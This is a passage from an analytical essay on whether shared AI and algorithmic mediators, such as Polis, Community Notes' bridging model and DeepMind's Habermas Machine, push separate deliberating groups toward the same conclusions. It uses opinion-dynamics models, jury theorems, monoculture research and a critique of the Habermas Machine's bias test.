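Statements that separate the camps score high on extremity, so Polis circulates divisive statements as well as popular ones. The last factor raises the priority of new statements, falling from 9 with no votes to 3 after ten. But priority also rises with agreement and falls with disagreement. Gelauff calculates that a statement everyone supported has 121 times the priority of an equally extreme one everyone opposed after ten votes, and 961 times after thirty. If city residents hear about the consultation first and reject a villager's objection, the villagers who join a week later may never see it. The order matters because people stop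 early; in conversations with many statements and more being added, the median participant answered 15% of those available.

Polis also makes opinion in different towns look similarly divided. Its search for clusters starts at two, so even a town in broad agreement will normally appear to have two camps. Of the 114 conversations with a reported number of clusters, 85 had exactly two. Someone who read forty such reports might conclude that the whole country is split in two over the charge, although part of the pattern comes from the software.

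Community Notes imposes a different kind of uniformity by placing all disagreement on a single scale. Andreou and Sirivianos refitted its model to 212.9 million public ratings of 2.33 million notes. Adding a second scale improved the model's predictions of ratings not used to fit it, while a third added very little. The first scale appears to run from political left to right. They interpret the second as trust in institutions such as health agencies and the mainstream press, though they are less certain of this label than of the scale's existence. Notes that divide raters on the second scale are much less likely to be published. Among heavily rated notes that caused little left-right division, X displayed 71.5% of those that also caused little division on the second scale and 11.7% of those that caused the most.

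These notes would not necessarily do well under a model with two scales. Their intercepts were low in both versions, and some of them may simply be less helpful. But a model with one scale treats a note that divides people over trust in institutions as mildly unpopular, and loses the information that one side found it useful. A consultation that used the one-scale model could make the same mistake in every town. It might detect the left–right divide over the charge per mile but miss the divide between residents who trust the council to spend the money on roads and those who don't.

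### Do these scores favour bland statements?

A statement with little content can score well. If a resident writes that roads should be well maintained, perhaps 98 of the 100 people in the larger cluster and 49 of the 50 in the smaller will agree. The statement scores 0.93, more than twice B's score, but gives the council no information about the charge. If all forty towns put such a statement at the top of their reports, they would seem to have reached the same conclusion even though no resident had changed their mind.

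There is plenty of agreement for the score to find. Gelauff reports that 81.7% of statements with at least ten votes from people other than their author drew more agreement than disagreement. Some conclusions of the Taiwanese consultation were unobjectionable, such as the importance of safety and of fair regulation. But participants also broadly supported requiring drivers to carry liability insurance, a specific demand that costs somebody money. Participants sometimes found agreement by changing the framing. Opponents of Uber tended to reject the claim that taxi drivers have bad manners, but they accepted that taxi services could improve. This could be seen as common ground that a fixed questionnaire would have missed, or as a complaint with its specific criticism removed.

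Community Notes has some protection against blandness because it asks raters whether a note is helpful, not whether they agree with it. A note that says only that a post lacks context helps nobody, even if everybody agrees with it. In the public data, notes succeed more often on subjects where the camps hardly differ. Andreou and Sirivianos found that X displayed 27.2% of notes about scams, 7.4% of those about elections and 6.7% of those about immigration. This pattern is not quite the same as blandness, since a note that exposes a fake giveaway is very specific. Words like "scam" and "giveaway" were typical of the notes that bridged the camps, and Andreou and Sirivianos attribute this mainly to the topic. They did not test wording or tone, so it is unclear whether the milder of two notes on immigration does better.

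Blandness is probably a bigger problem in deliberation than in fact-checking, because people are more likely to agree with an empty statement than to rate it helpful. Polis also lists the statements that most distinguish each cluster, so organisers can limit the problem by reporting a town's disagreements along with its shared views. Readers of X can't see these divisions in the same way, because notes that only one camp supports stay hidden from the public.

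### Language models on top of the votes

The original Polis analyses only votes, not language. Small and colleagues note that it therefore worked in Traditional Chinese without any adjustment. In *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023), members of the same team considered using language models to help facilitate, moderate and summarise conversations. Each of these uses would give the language model some of the influence that a drafting model has.

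In the Uber consultation, for example, human moderators removed statements that repeated a sentiment someone had already expressed. A language model could do this much faster, but it might treat "villages have no buses" and "wheelchair users can't get on the bus" as the same objection, and it would do so in all forty towns. Using a model to write the summary is less dangerous in one respect, because the votes are kept alongside it, and anyone can check whether the summary plays down a statement with a high consensus score. The Habermas Machine offers no comparable list of what most people in each camp had already endorsed. But a busy official may read only the summary and never check the votes.

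In late 2025 X began letting developers enrol AI accounts that write Community Notes, which humans still rate. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study by the think tank R Street Institute, covers September 2025 to March 2026, when 24 AI accounts wrote 31,464 notes, or 7.4% of the total. Their monthly share rose from 0.2% to 12.7%. X displayed 18.0% of the AI notes and 8.9% of the human ones. Most notes never get enough ratings for a verdict, but among those that did, the verdict was favourable for 88.8% of AI notes and 68.5% of human notes.

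These figures don't show that a language model writes a better note about the same post. The AI accounts choose which posts to annotate, and X only lets them annotate posts that they classify as misleading, whereas about 18% of human notes concern posts that the writer considers accurate. The AI notes had a higher display rate in every main topic, including politics (15.8% against 5.7%), so choice of topic doesn't fully explain the gap. Raters praised the AI notes' directness, sourcing and neutral tone. This is consistent with bridging favouring a neutral style, but the AI notes also cited more sources (2.2 on average against 1.4), and the study does not separate the effect of tone from that of sourcing.

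The concentration of authorship matters more for convergence. Each of the seven busiest AI accounts wrote over 2,000 notes, while only one human passed 1,000. AI notes relied heavily on outlets such as Reuters, the BBC and Snopes. X has not published which models the accounts use, so 24 accounts could run on far fewer models. Human raters can still reject any note, and the bridging rule stops notes that one camp dislikes, but it does not stop habits that both camps accept, such as always citing the same few sources or leaving out the same kind of context. A drafted statement whose framing offends nobody can get through in the same way.

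### What the public data can establish

X's change of rule in 2022 is the nearest thing to a comparison between two mediators on these platforms. Bertani and colleagues studied 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors from the months before and after it. They fitted the same model to both periods and found that contributors' positions on the scale split less cleanly into two opposing blocs after the change, with the measure of this split falling from 0.740 to 0.649. Negative interactions rose from 32% to 39% of the total, so contributors disagreed more often, but their disagreements followed the two blocs less closely. The pattern held among contributors active in both periods, and X had announced the new rule to them in a banner. If the rule caused these shifts, a ranking method can alter how people judge each other's contributions as well as which contributions it selects.

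Bertani and colleagues say that their data cannot establish the cause, since other things on the platform changed too. One alternative explanation is the war in Ukraine. Russia's full-scale invasion began four days before X changed the rule, and probably brought a wave of notes about the war. In Andreou and Sirivianos's much later data, notes on Ukraine divide left from right less than the average note does and split people more on the second scale. A shift of attention to the war could therefore have blurred the division between the two camps even if the algorithm had no effect. It is also unclear whether the notes improved. Ten independent evaluators rated a sample of later notes as more helpful on average than earlier ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

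No study seems to have compared the conclusions of separate Polis conversations on the same question. Gelauff found no earlier large-scale analysis of Polis's outputs, and examines how 119 conversations ran, not whether they reached similar conclusions. Even forty conversations on the same question would not reveal the mediator's effect if they all used the same settings because, as with any single mediator, there would be no alternative to compare them with.

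A partial test is possible because the full voting record of a Polis conversation is often public. A researcher can apply a different clustering method or consensus score to the same votes and see which statements rank highest, which would isolate the effect of the scoring. Gelauff also describes a randomised trial by Venkat (2024) that showed people summaries produced by different algorithms. Participants felt better represented by the summary from an algorithm based on voting theory than by the one from Polis. The trial did not test whether the choice of algorithm makes separate groups look more alike.

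Re-scoring old votes can't reveal the effect of the order in which people saw the statements, because that order helped determine which votes exist. Gelauff discovered that a programming error had switched off the priority formula between March 2025 and July 2026, so that Polis chose statements with equal odds. Conversations from those months could be compared with earlier ones. A researcher would first have to establish which conversations the error affected, since many organisers run their own copies of the software, and would then need enough conversations on similar questions from both periods.

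## What mathematical models say about a shared mediator

Comparisons between mediators are rare, but a mathematical model can show what a slant of a given size would do, even though it can't show that a real mediator has one. It can also show whether a small slant stays small when people keep responding to one another, and how much weaker the agreement of many groups is as evidence if one system may have pushed them all the same way.

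### The invisible neighbour

Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, model a social network in which an AI system alters the opinions that people hear from one another, for example by polishing posts before anyone else reads them. An opinion is a number from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). Each person starts with an opinion and revises it step by step:

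new opinion = *λ* × own starting opinion + (1 − *λ*) × weighted average of neighbours' opinions, as altered by the AI

The number *λ* measures stubbornness. Without the AI, this is the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which dates from 1990 and which researchers have since tested in experiments with people. In the simplest version, the AI alters an opinion *x* as follows:

*f*(*x*) = *m* *x* + (1 − *m*) *v*

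Here *v* is the position the AI treats as neutral. The AI moves every opinion towards *v*, unless it is already there, and moves it further when *m* is smaller. With *m* = 0.9 and *v* = 0.7, an opinion of 0.3 reaches other people as 0.34.

Putting the second formula into the first shows that a listener with a stubbornness of 0.4 gives a weight of 0.40 to their own starting opinion, 0.54 to what their neighbours really think, and 0.06 to *v*. The *v* term is the same for everyone with that stubbornness and stays fixed throughout the discussion. Tsirtsis and colleagues therefore compare the AI to an "invisible neighbor" who talks to everybody and never changes their mind.

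Opinions in this version always settle at a single equilibrium. Suppose that everyone is equally stubborn and that the influence weights preserve the group's average, as they do when friends influence each other equally. Without the AI, the average then ends where it began. With the AI, it moves by

shift in the average = (1 − *λ*) / (1 − *m*(1 − *λ*)) × (1 − *m*)(*v* − starting average)

The part after the multiplication sign is the one-off bias, the amount by which the AI would change the average if it altered everyone's starting opinion once. The fraction in front of it is greater than 1 whenever *m*(1 − *λ*) is greater than *λ*, so discussion amplifies the bias unless people are fairly stubborn. This happens because people whom the AI has moved pass the change on to their neighbours, and the AI adds its bias again on the way. With *m* = 0.9, the amplification approaches a factor of 10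 as stubbornness approaches zero.

Real AI edits aren't linear, and not everybody uses them, so Tsirtsis and colleagues also ran simulations. They used a network of 81,306 Twitter users with about 1.77 million links, and gave each simulated user a starting opinion and a level of stubbornness. They modeled the AI's changes with a curve fitted to edits by Google's Gemma 3, which had shifted real posts in one direction on most topics. They ran each simulation for 100 steps and repeated it 20 times.

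In one scenario about abortion, 40% of users started out in favour. Without the AI, the average opinion stayed on the "against" side. As more users let the AI edit their posts, the average moved towards "in favour", the direction of Gemma's slant. The researchers then varied users' starting opinions and stubbornness, and compared a network where the AI edited 60% of users' posts with one where it edited nobody's. The average always shifted in the direction of the slant, by up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. The shift was largest when opinion was almost evenly split and the AI favoured the smaller side. Networks from Facebook and Google Plus gave similar results.

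The ratio of 8.9 is the highest in the simulations, so it shouldn't be read as typical. The simulated users never notice that an AI has altered a post and never discount it for that reason. In another variant, people became less stubborn the more their neighbours' views differed from their own. The average opinion then ended up less far on the AI's side, although the simpler model suggests the opposite. How far a slant spreads may therefore depend on how people respond to disagreement, which was assumed in the simulations rather than measured. Tsirtsis and colleagues call for a large study with real users to find out.

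### Two towns that never meet

All these people belong to one network. Deliberating groups are usually separate, but the model still applies to them because the same invisible neighbour can be added to any number of groups. The model also fits a mediator that writes one statement for the whole group. If every member gives equal weight to every other member, altering each opinion and then averaging gives the same result as averaging first and then altering the average. The mediator's statement is then the group's average opinion, moved a tenth of the way towards *v*.

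Take two towns with no contact between them, using invented numbers. Average support for a charge per mile starts at 0.30 in Town A and 0.50 in Town B. Both towns use a mediator with *m* = 0.9 and *v* = 0.7, and everyone has a stubbornness of 0.4. At equilibrium,

final average = 0.87 × starting average + 0.13 × *v*

Town A settles near 0.35 and Town B near 0.53. The weight on *v* is 0.13, about twice the pull of 0.06 in a single step, and the gap between the towns has shrunk by 13%. Stubbornness matters a great deal:

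| Stubbornness | Town A, starting at 0.300 | Town B, starting at 0.500 | Reduction in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.310 | 0.505 | 2% |
| 0.4 | 0.352 | 0.526 | 13% |
| 0.1 | 0.489 | 0.595 | 47% |

In the same model, convergence within a group is weak evidence of convergence across groups. With a stubbornness of 0.4, differences between members of one town shrink by 60% whether or not the mediator has a slant, because everyone in the town reads the same statement.

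The mediator also moves some towns more than others, which the simple formula for the mediator effect leaves out. Town A moves by 0.052 and Town B by 0.026, because A starts further from *v*. A third town that started at 0.90 would move down, to about 0.87.

Real mediation is also much shorter than the model's endless discussion. After two steps, one for each of the Habermas Machine's rounds of drafts, Town A would be at 0.337, a shift of 0.037. That shift is 71% of the eventual one and slightly less than the one-off bias of 0.04, so with these numbers a brief process would not amplify that bias. Amplification is more of a concern when a mediator stays with a group for many rounds, or when residents bring its framing into other conversations it mediates.

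### What agreement between groups is worth

Even a weak shared influence greatly reduces the information in a large number of groups. Suppose that each group's result has the same variance *s*² and that the errors of any two groups have a correlation of *r*. The average of *N* results then has a variance of *s*²(1 + (*N* − 1)*r*)/*N*. An average of *n* independent results has a variance of *s*²/*n*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent groups:

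*n* = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*)

With a correlation of 0.05, 10 groups count as about 7 independent groups, 100 as about 17, and 1,000 as fewer than 20. The effective number can't exceed 1/*r*, which here is 20. A correlation this small would be practically impossible to notice by comparing two groups, even though it makes most of the 1,000 redundant.

A fairly small mediator effect can produce this correlation. Suppose the mediators that organisers could choose differ in how far they push a group, with a standard deviation of 2 points on a 100-point scale, and chance events within a group add variation with a standard deviation of 8.7 points. Groups with the same mediator then have 4/(4 + 75.7), or 0.05, of their variance in common. The average of 100 groups would have a standard error of about 0.9 points if each group had a different mediator, and about 2.2 points if they all had the same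 one. With a single mediator, recruiting more groups can never bring the standard error below 2 points.

Human mediators are not fully independent either. If they had all taken the same training course, the correlation between their groups might be 0.02, and 100 groups would then count as about 34 independent ones, twice as many as with the shared AI in this example.

The damage is worse when the groups give a yes-or-no verdict and the mediator might determine it. Suppose that ten groups consider a factual claim, such as that a charge per mile would reduce congestion. Each group says yes with probability 0.6 if the claim is true and 0.4 if it is false, and all ten say yes. If the groups are independent, this result is (0.6/0.4)¹⁰, or about 58, times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. This likelihood ratio determines how far a reader should revise their opinion, so someone who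 thought the claim had an even chance of being true should now be 98% confident in it.

Now allow for a chance *c* that the mediator carries every group to yes, whether or not the claim is true. The likelihood ratio becomes

(*c* + (1 − *c*) × 0.6¹⁰) / (*c* + (1 − *c*) × 0.4¹⁰)

| Chance that the mediator carries every group to yes | Likelihood ratio | Confidence of someone who began at 50% |
|---|---|---|
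| 0 | 58 | 98% |
| 0.1% | 6.4 | 86% |
| 1% | 1.6 | 61% |
| 10% | 1.05 | 51% |

Ten independent groups would all say yes to a true claim only 0.6% of the time, so unanimity suggests that the mediator steered them all to the same answer. If the prior chance of such steering is 10%, a yes from a single group has a likelihood ratio of 1.39, and ten unanimous yeses are weaker evidence than one. One dissenting group would make the others more credible, because it would show that the mediator hadn't steered them all. Nine yeses and one no would have a likelihood ratio of about 26.

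These numbers assume that the mediator sways either every group or none. A real mediator might sway most groups but not all, in which case a single dissenting group would prove less. It might also sway groups toward yes more often when the claim is true. If it led every group to yes 10% of the time when the claim was true and 5% of the time when it was false, ten unanimous yes verdicts would have a likelihood ratio of about 2, and would provide about as much evidence as the mediator's opinion alone.

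### Jury theorems with a common cause

The Condorcet jury theorem, from 1785, gives a mathematical basis for the belief that many groups are wiser than one. If each voter, whether a person or a town, is more likely to be right than wrong, and the voters are independent, the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty as the number of voters grows. With 101 voters who are each right 60% of the time, that chance is 98%.

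*Independent Opinions?* (2013), by Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann, explains that people's opinions can be statistically dependent even if they form them without any contact, because the same things influence them all. In a 2011 talk on this work, *Epistemic Democracy with defensible premises*, they argued that one can treat votes as independent only after holding all their common causes fixed, including causes that are not evidence. A shared mediator can be both kinds of common cause, since it passes on arguments, which are evidence, and may also present one side more warmly, which is not evidence.

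The classical theorem requires that voters share no influence that comes between the truth and their votes. More exactly, the truth must be the latest common cause of the votes, as Dietrich and List explain in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*. In a courtroom, they note, the latest common cause is usually the evidence that all the jurors have seen. If that evidence is misleading, adding jurors doesn't help. A mediator shared by many towns has the same role as that evidence. If it has a 10% chance of leading every town to the wrong answer, the majority of 101 towns is right about 88% of the time, and no number of towns can raise this above 90%.

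Holding the mediator fixed would make the towns independent again, but the theorem's conclusion might still not hold. If this particular mediator misleads people, each town is more likely to be wrong than right, and adding towns would make a wrong majority more likely. *Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2016) describes a general tension between assuming that voters are independent and assuming that they are competent.

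Jury theorems also assume that one of the alternatives is objectively correct, which Dietrich and Spiekermann describe as the theorems' main metaphysical assumption. This holds for the claim about congestion but is doubtful for the question of whether city drivers should pay more so that villagers can pay less. Even on such a question, organisers usually want to learn what most residents would support after an informed discussion, and that does have a right answer. A shared mediator can mislead them about it as easily as it can about congestion.

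### The monoculture paradox

Research on algorithms in hiring and lending has examined a similar problem, called monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm or on systems with shared components. One concern is that a shared algorithm will fail everywhere at once. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that a shared algorithm can also lower the overall quality of decisions when it is working normally and is more accurate than what it replaces.

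In the model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own evaluator or an algorithm available to both. The two evaluators are equally accurate and make independent errors, and the algorithm is more accurate than either. A random draw decides which firm hires first. That firm hires the top candidate in its ranking, and the other firm then hires the remaining candidate it ranks highest.

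Suppose there are three candidates, worth 2, 1 and 0 to either firm. The correct ranking is the most likely one. Each swap of neighbouring candidates needed to get from the correct ranking to another multiplies the other ranking's probability by 0.5 for the private evaluators and by 0.46 for the algorithm. The table gives the average value of the person a firm hires. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from Kleinberg and Raghavan.

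| | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 1.241 | 1.229 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 1.277 | 1.236 |

A firm gains by switching to the algorithm, which is the better tool, whatever its rival does. But when both firms switch, each ends up with 1.236, slightly less than the 1.241 each had when both relied on their own evaluators.

This happens because, if both firms use the algorithm, the firm that hires second has to take the algorithm's second choice. With an independent ranking, it could often hire that ranking's first choice. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to a committee filling two posts, which may do better to draw up a new ranking the next day than to hire the runner-up from its first list. Their theorem has two conditions. First, when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top choice in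 either must be better on average than the second choice in the same ranking. Second, a firm that hires second must do better on average if its rival used a less accurate ranking. When both hold, however accurate the private evaluators are, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will adopt even though it leaves them jointly worse off.

### Shared parts instead of a shared system

Mediators from rival firms may share only some components, such as a language model or its training data. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) tested whether systems with shared components tend to fail the same people. They divided the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently. A result of 1 means the overlap is no larger than chance would produce. The same measure would work for arguments. If two mediators each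 leave out 20% of residents' objections, they would both leave out the same objection 4% of the time if their omissions were independent. If they do so 10% of the time, the result is 2.5.

Bommasani and colleagues found that, on three fairness datasets, systems trained on the same data reliably failed the same people more often. Sharing a foundation model (a large model that developers adapt to many tasks) gave mixed results, and much depended on how developers adapted it. Training only a small classifier on top of the unchanged model led to more overlap in failures than fine-tuning the model itself. By analogy, two mediators that only give different instructions to the same language model might be more alike than two that have each fine-tuned it. This is a guess, because the researchers studied classifiers built on much older models, not systems that write text.

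Running a shared system several times can help with some failures. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) ask how to get several accurate predictors from a single dataset without having them all fail in the same cases. They separate errors caused by randomness in the learning procedure, which fresh runs can correct, from errors caused by the data. If the data contain nothing about some small group of people, every run may get that group wrong, and only more data will help. For example, a random sample of 100 people has a 37% chance of missing a group that makes up 1% of the population, while a sample of 300 has a 5% chance. Something similar probably applies to a mediator that sometimes drops the villagers' complaint about buses. If it drops the complaint by chance, generating more drafts will bring it back, but if its training left it unable to recognise the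 complaint as important, 64 drafts could all omit it.

### Does the theory of hiring apply to deliberation?

Raghavan has since become less worried about monoculture. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) concludes that it is less harmful than its critics suppose, but several of the paper's arguments depend on features of the job market that deliberation lacks.

The most important is exclusivity. Once one firm hires a candidate, the next firm can't, which causes the loss in Kleinberg and Raghavan's paradox. Towns don't compete for policies this way. If the best plan is a charge per mile with a discount for villages, all forty towns can adopt it. Each would therefore do well to use the most accurate mediator available, and the paradox doesn't arise for its own decision.

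A shared mediator can make each town more accurate but make their combined conclusion less accurate. Suppose that three towns, each with its own mediator, independently reach the right answer 60% of the time. Their majority is right 64.8% of the time. If they switch to a shared mediator that always determines the result and is right 62% of the time, each town becomes more accurate, but the majority is right only 62% of the time. With 41 towns, the shared mediator would have to be right about 90% of the time to match the majority of independent towns. The ministry that reads all the results bears this loss, so no single town has a reason to avoid it.

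Critics of monoculture also fear that it will lead every firm to reject the same people, leaving them without work. Hedden and Raghavan reply that the number of jobs is fixed. Forty firms with forty posts will hire forty people whichever algorithms they use, and a candidate who comes second at one firm can come first at the next. This reply is convincing for jobs but not for arguments, because nothing guarantees that forty group statements will contain forty different objections. A shared mediator could leave the same minority view out of all of them. Hedden and Raghavan concede something similar about film awards, where every jury could honour the same actor. They expect awards shows to avoid this because viewers would lose interest in the later ceremonies. Towns don't face this pressure, and a council may even be reassured to reach the same conclusion as its neighbours.

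Hedden and Raghavan take a further objection more seriously. If everyone follows the same recommendations, they may never discover that a neglected option is better. Hedden and Raghavan study this with a standard problem in which people repeatedly choose between two options of unknown quality, always picking the one with the better record so far. An unlucky start can lead them to abandon the better option for good. The researchers compare one population that shares all its information with several groups that each see only their own results, and prove that over a long enough period, the single population is more likely to end up without enough evidence to identify the better option. Firms partly avoid this problem because they can't all hire the same person, but towns can all adopt the same policy. If a mediator steers every town towards discounts for villages, the towns may never try spending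 the money on buses. The analogy is imperfect, because a town's policy also depends on its councillors, budget and voters, any of which may lead it to try something else.

The models also assume that one true ranking of the candidates holds for every firm, which Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge is a simplification. The assumption fits deliberation even less well, because the best statement for a village may differ from the best one for a city. In that case, a mediator that produced the same text for both would fail at least one of them, however accurate it was on average. Uniformity therefore does more harm in deliberation than the hiring models suggest.

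Other points in defence of monoculture apply quite well to mediation. Hedden and Raghavan stress that separate decision-makers are rarely independent to begin with. Hiring managers share prejudices, for example in favour of attractive candidates, and algorithms often learn from overlapping data. Human mediators with a common professional culture and AI mediators from different suppliers are rarely independent either.

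They also suggest combining many algorithms into one. In their simulations of hiring, a shared system that averaged all the firms' estimates chose better candidates than the firms did separately, and separate firms did better than an ordinary shared algorithm. A shared mediator could similarly collect drafts from several language models and let each town choose among them, which would reduce the risk that all the candidate statements lean the same way. Combining the models improves each statement, but the towns' results would still share whatever errors the combined system makes, so agreement among forty towns would be weaker evidence than agreement among forty independent opinions.

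A shared system is also a single target for people who want to manipulate it. In hiring, an applicant may learn to score well on one algorithm without becoming better at the job. In deliberation, a campaign group could find out which phrases a mediator tends to keep and supply them to its supporters in every town. Hedden and Raghavan point out that separate algorithms don't remove this temptation, since an applicant can study one firm's algorithm and ignore the rest. But a campaign that wants to influence the whole country has much less work to do if it only has to study one mediator instead of forty.

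### When uniformity is harmless or useful

A shared mediator does little harm if each group decides only for itself and nobody counts the groups' agreement as evidence. For example, forty parish councils could all use the same system to plan their own playgrounds. Each council should still care whether the system represents its residents fairly, but other councils' use of it would not make it less fair to them.

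Uniformity is a benefit when it consists of getting facts right, for example when a mediator corrects the same mistaken belief in every town.

A common mediator can also make it easier to compare towns, just as a miscalibrated ruler can still show which of two planks is longer. This works if the mediator pushes every town by the same amount. The invisible neighbour, however, moves distant towns more than near ones, which makes differences look smaller than they are. In the example of Towns A and B, the order stays the same but the gap shrinks by 13%.

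Hedden and Raghavan note that bias may be easier to detect and remove when one algorithm produces all the results than when many interacting algorithms do. If forty towns share a mediator that drops rural objections, an analyst who finds the fault can have it corrected for all of them at once. If each town used a different mediator, the same fault might affect only three towns, and perhaps nobody would look closely enough to find it.

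## The Habermas Machine experiments and their test across groups

To find such a fault, an analyst needs records of many groups that took the same questions to the same mediator. The best public records of this kind come from experiments with the Habermas Machine that Google DeepMind ran in 2023 with 5,734 people in the UK. Most of the experiments tested whether the machine helps members of a single group agree. But in a "virtual citizens' assembly", roughly forty groups discussed the same nine questions, and on several questions participants' views moved in the same direction. Tessler and colleagues concluded that a slant in the machine's statements did not cause this. Their test could have missed a fairly large slant, especially one that was the same in every group.

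### Results within groups

To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and randomly picked one member of each to mediate. These mediators received instructions on writing group statements and earned a bonus whenever the group preferred their statement, but they weren't professionals. In each round, the other members read one statement from the machine and one from the human mediator, and they preferred the machine's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, but members still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

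The researchers measured agreement within a group as the gap between the percentage of members on one side of a proposition and the percentage on the other. A group that splits four to one scores 60 points, and a unanimous group scores 100. In three cohorts that used the machine, agreement rose by about eight points on average, and in one of them the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. In another 75 groups, members read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator, and agreement did not change.

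Mediation therefore had an effect that reading alone did not, but that effect may depend little on the mediator being a machine. In an exploratory analysis, Tessler and colleagues found similar convergence in the rounds where the human mediator's statement won. According to *habermas machine*, the two kinds of mediator increased agreement about equally. The comparison is imperfect because members had also read the machine's statement in those rounds, and the rounds that a human wins may differ from the rest. If the result holds up, private mediation brings members closer together whether the mediator is a human or a machine, but the position they converge on could still depend on the mediator.

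The statements seem to matter. The more strongly participants endorsed the final statement, the more their later ratings reflected other members' initial views. Tessler and colleagues take this as a sign that a good statement of common ground allowed people to change their views. If they are right, a slanted statement could also change people's views.

The machine treated minorities within a group quite well. In divided groups, they made up 29% of members on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. Members' own views more often moved toward the majority, which grew in 29% to 32% of divided rounds, while the minority grew in 20% to 26%. By contrast, every model that summarised 1,000 American opinions in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) represented people who considered themselves a minority less well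 than everyone else. A text that covers 1,000 people has far less room for each of them than one that covers five, so the two findings needn't conflict.

A mediator can give minorities their fair weight on average and still favour one answer. Suppose half of all groups have two members in favour of a charge per mile and three against, and the other half have three in favour and two against. The mediator always gives supporters 0.1 more weight than their share of the members. The minority then gets a weight of 0.5 in the first set of groups and 0.3 in the second, for an average of 0.4, which equals its share. An analyst who checked only the average minority weight would find the mediator proportional, even though it favoured the charge in every group.

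### Nine questions, one mediator

For the assembly, the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that has run citizens' assemblies, recruited 200 people to match the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. They met online for an hour a week over three weeks in April and May 2023 and discussed three questions at each meeting. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, reanalysed the public data and counted 309 complete rounds on eight of the nine questions, or about 39 groups per question.

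The table gives the share of participants who agreed with each proposition before and after. A P value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if nothing had really changed.

| Proposition | Before | After | Evidence that average ratings moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try to reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% | P < 0.001 |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% | P < 0.001 |
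| Do more to encourage national pride | 42% | 57% | P < 0.05 |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% | P < 0.05 |
| Reach net zero emissions by 2050 | 75% | 80% | P < 0.05 |
| Provide free childcare from birth | 33% opposed | 41% opposed | Not significant (P = 0.156) |
| Apply to rejoin the European Union | – | – | No change |
| Raise the retirement age from 66 to 68 | – | – | No clear shift |
| The internet has been good for humanity | – | – | No clear shift |

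Tessler and colleagues call this analysis exploratory, so it deserves less confidence than a test they had committed to in advance. Running nine tests also raises the chance of a false alarm, but fewer than one would be expected at the usual 5% threshold, so five shifts are hard to put down to luck. The results on prisons and asylum would survive even a strict correction for the number of tests, but the other three might not.

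The figures are averages over participants, so they don't show how many of the forty or so groups moved, or whether the groups ended closer together as well as moving in the same direction.

A simple left-wing slant would not produce this pattern. Fewer prisoners, easier asylum, a higher minimum wage and net zero are all more popular on the left, but national pride isn't, and opinion on childcare moved, if anything, against the left-wing position. The five shifts all went towards "yes", which could happen if the mediator tends to accept the premise of whatever question it receives. The evidence for this is weak, since five coin tosses all land on the same side one time in sixteen, and on childcare people leaned towards "no".

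The design rules out some other causes of convergence. Participants gave their two ratings about an hour apart, far too short a time for public opinion to drift. The assembly had no expert testimony or fact-finding phase, so the groups had little shared material apart from the questions. The convergence could still come from the participants' own reflection, the arguments they contributed, or the machine's handling of those arguments. Because members communicated only through the machine, it is especially hard to tell here whether good arguments or a slanted mediator produced the convergence.

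Support on asylum rose from 39% to 51%, so an organiser would report a bare majority. If 5 of those 12 points came from the mediator, support would have reached only 46% without it, and the organiser would have reported a minority.

### How the researchers looked for a slant

To measure where a text stands on a question, Tessler and colleagues used two short reference texts: a "yes" text that agrees with a proposition, for example that taxes should go up, and a "no" text that rejects it. A program called Sentence-T5 converted these and every opinion and group statement into embeddings of 768 numbers. The line from the "no" embedding to the "yes" embedding is the position axis, and a text's position score is the point on this axis closest to the text. If *y*, *n* and *t* are the embeddings of "yes", "no" and the text, one way to write it is

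position score = (*t* − *n*) · (*y* − *n*) / |*y* − *n*|²

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. On this scale, the "no" text scores 0 and the "yes" text scores 1. For example, if each embedding had only two numbers, "no" might be at (0, 0) and "yes" at (4, 0), and a text at (3, 2) would score 0.75.

The researchers used these scores to calculate an "agree bias" for each group on each question, which is the share of the machine's statements for that group that scored closer to "yes" than the group's median opinion. Suppose that five members' opinions score 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7, so the median is 0.4. If six of the machine's eight statements score above 0.4, the agree bias is 0.75. If slanted statements sway people, more members should move towards "yes" in groups with a high agree bias.

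Tessler and colleagues found a slope of 0.11 (standard error 0.07, P = 0.152) between the agree bias and the proportion of members who moved towards "yes", which did not differ significantly from zero. They wrote that this "argues against the claim that LLM bias drives the consistent change in belief". They could also point out that 96% of group statements scored within the range of the members' own opinions, so the machine rarely took a more extreme position than anyone in the group. This check is useful but mild, because a statement can lie well to one side of the median and still fall within the range.

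The claim in the article's summary that the shifts "were not attributable to biases in the AI" is stronger than the test can support. In a later paper, Tessler, Evans and colleagues mention only "convergent shifts in position across groups on certain topics" and call for tools that continuously check whether an AI mediator is fair.

### How large an effect the test leaves open

An even-handed mediator would place about half of its statements on each side of the median, giving an agree bias of 0.5. One slanted entirely towards "yes" would have an agree bias of 1. If the slope relates one proportion to another, as the article's description suggests, the estimate of 0.11 means that replacing the first mediator with the second would move an extra 5.5% of members towards "yes".

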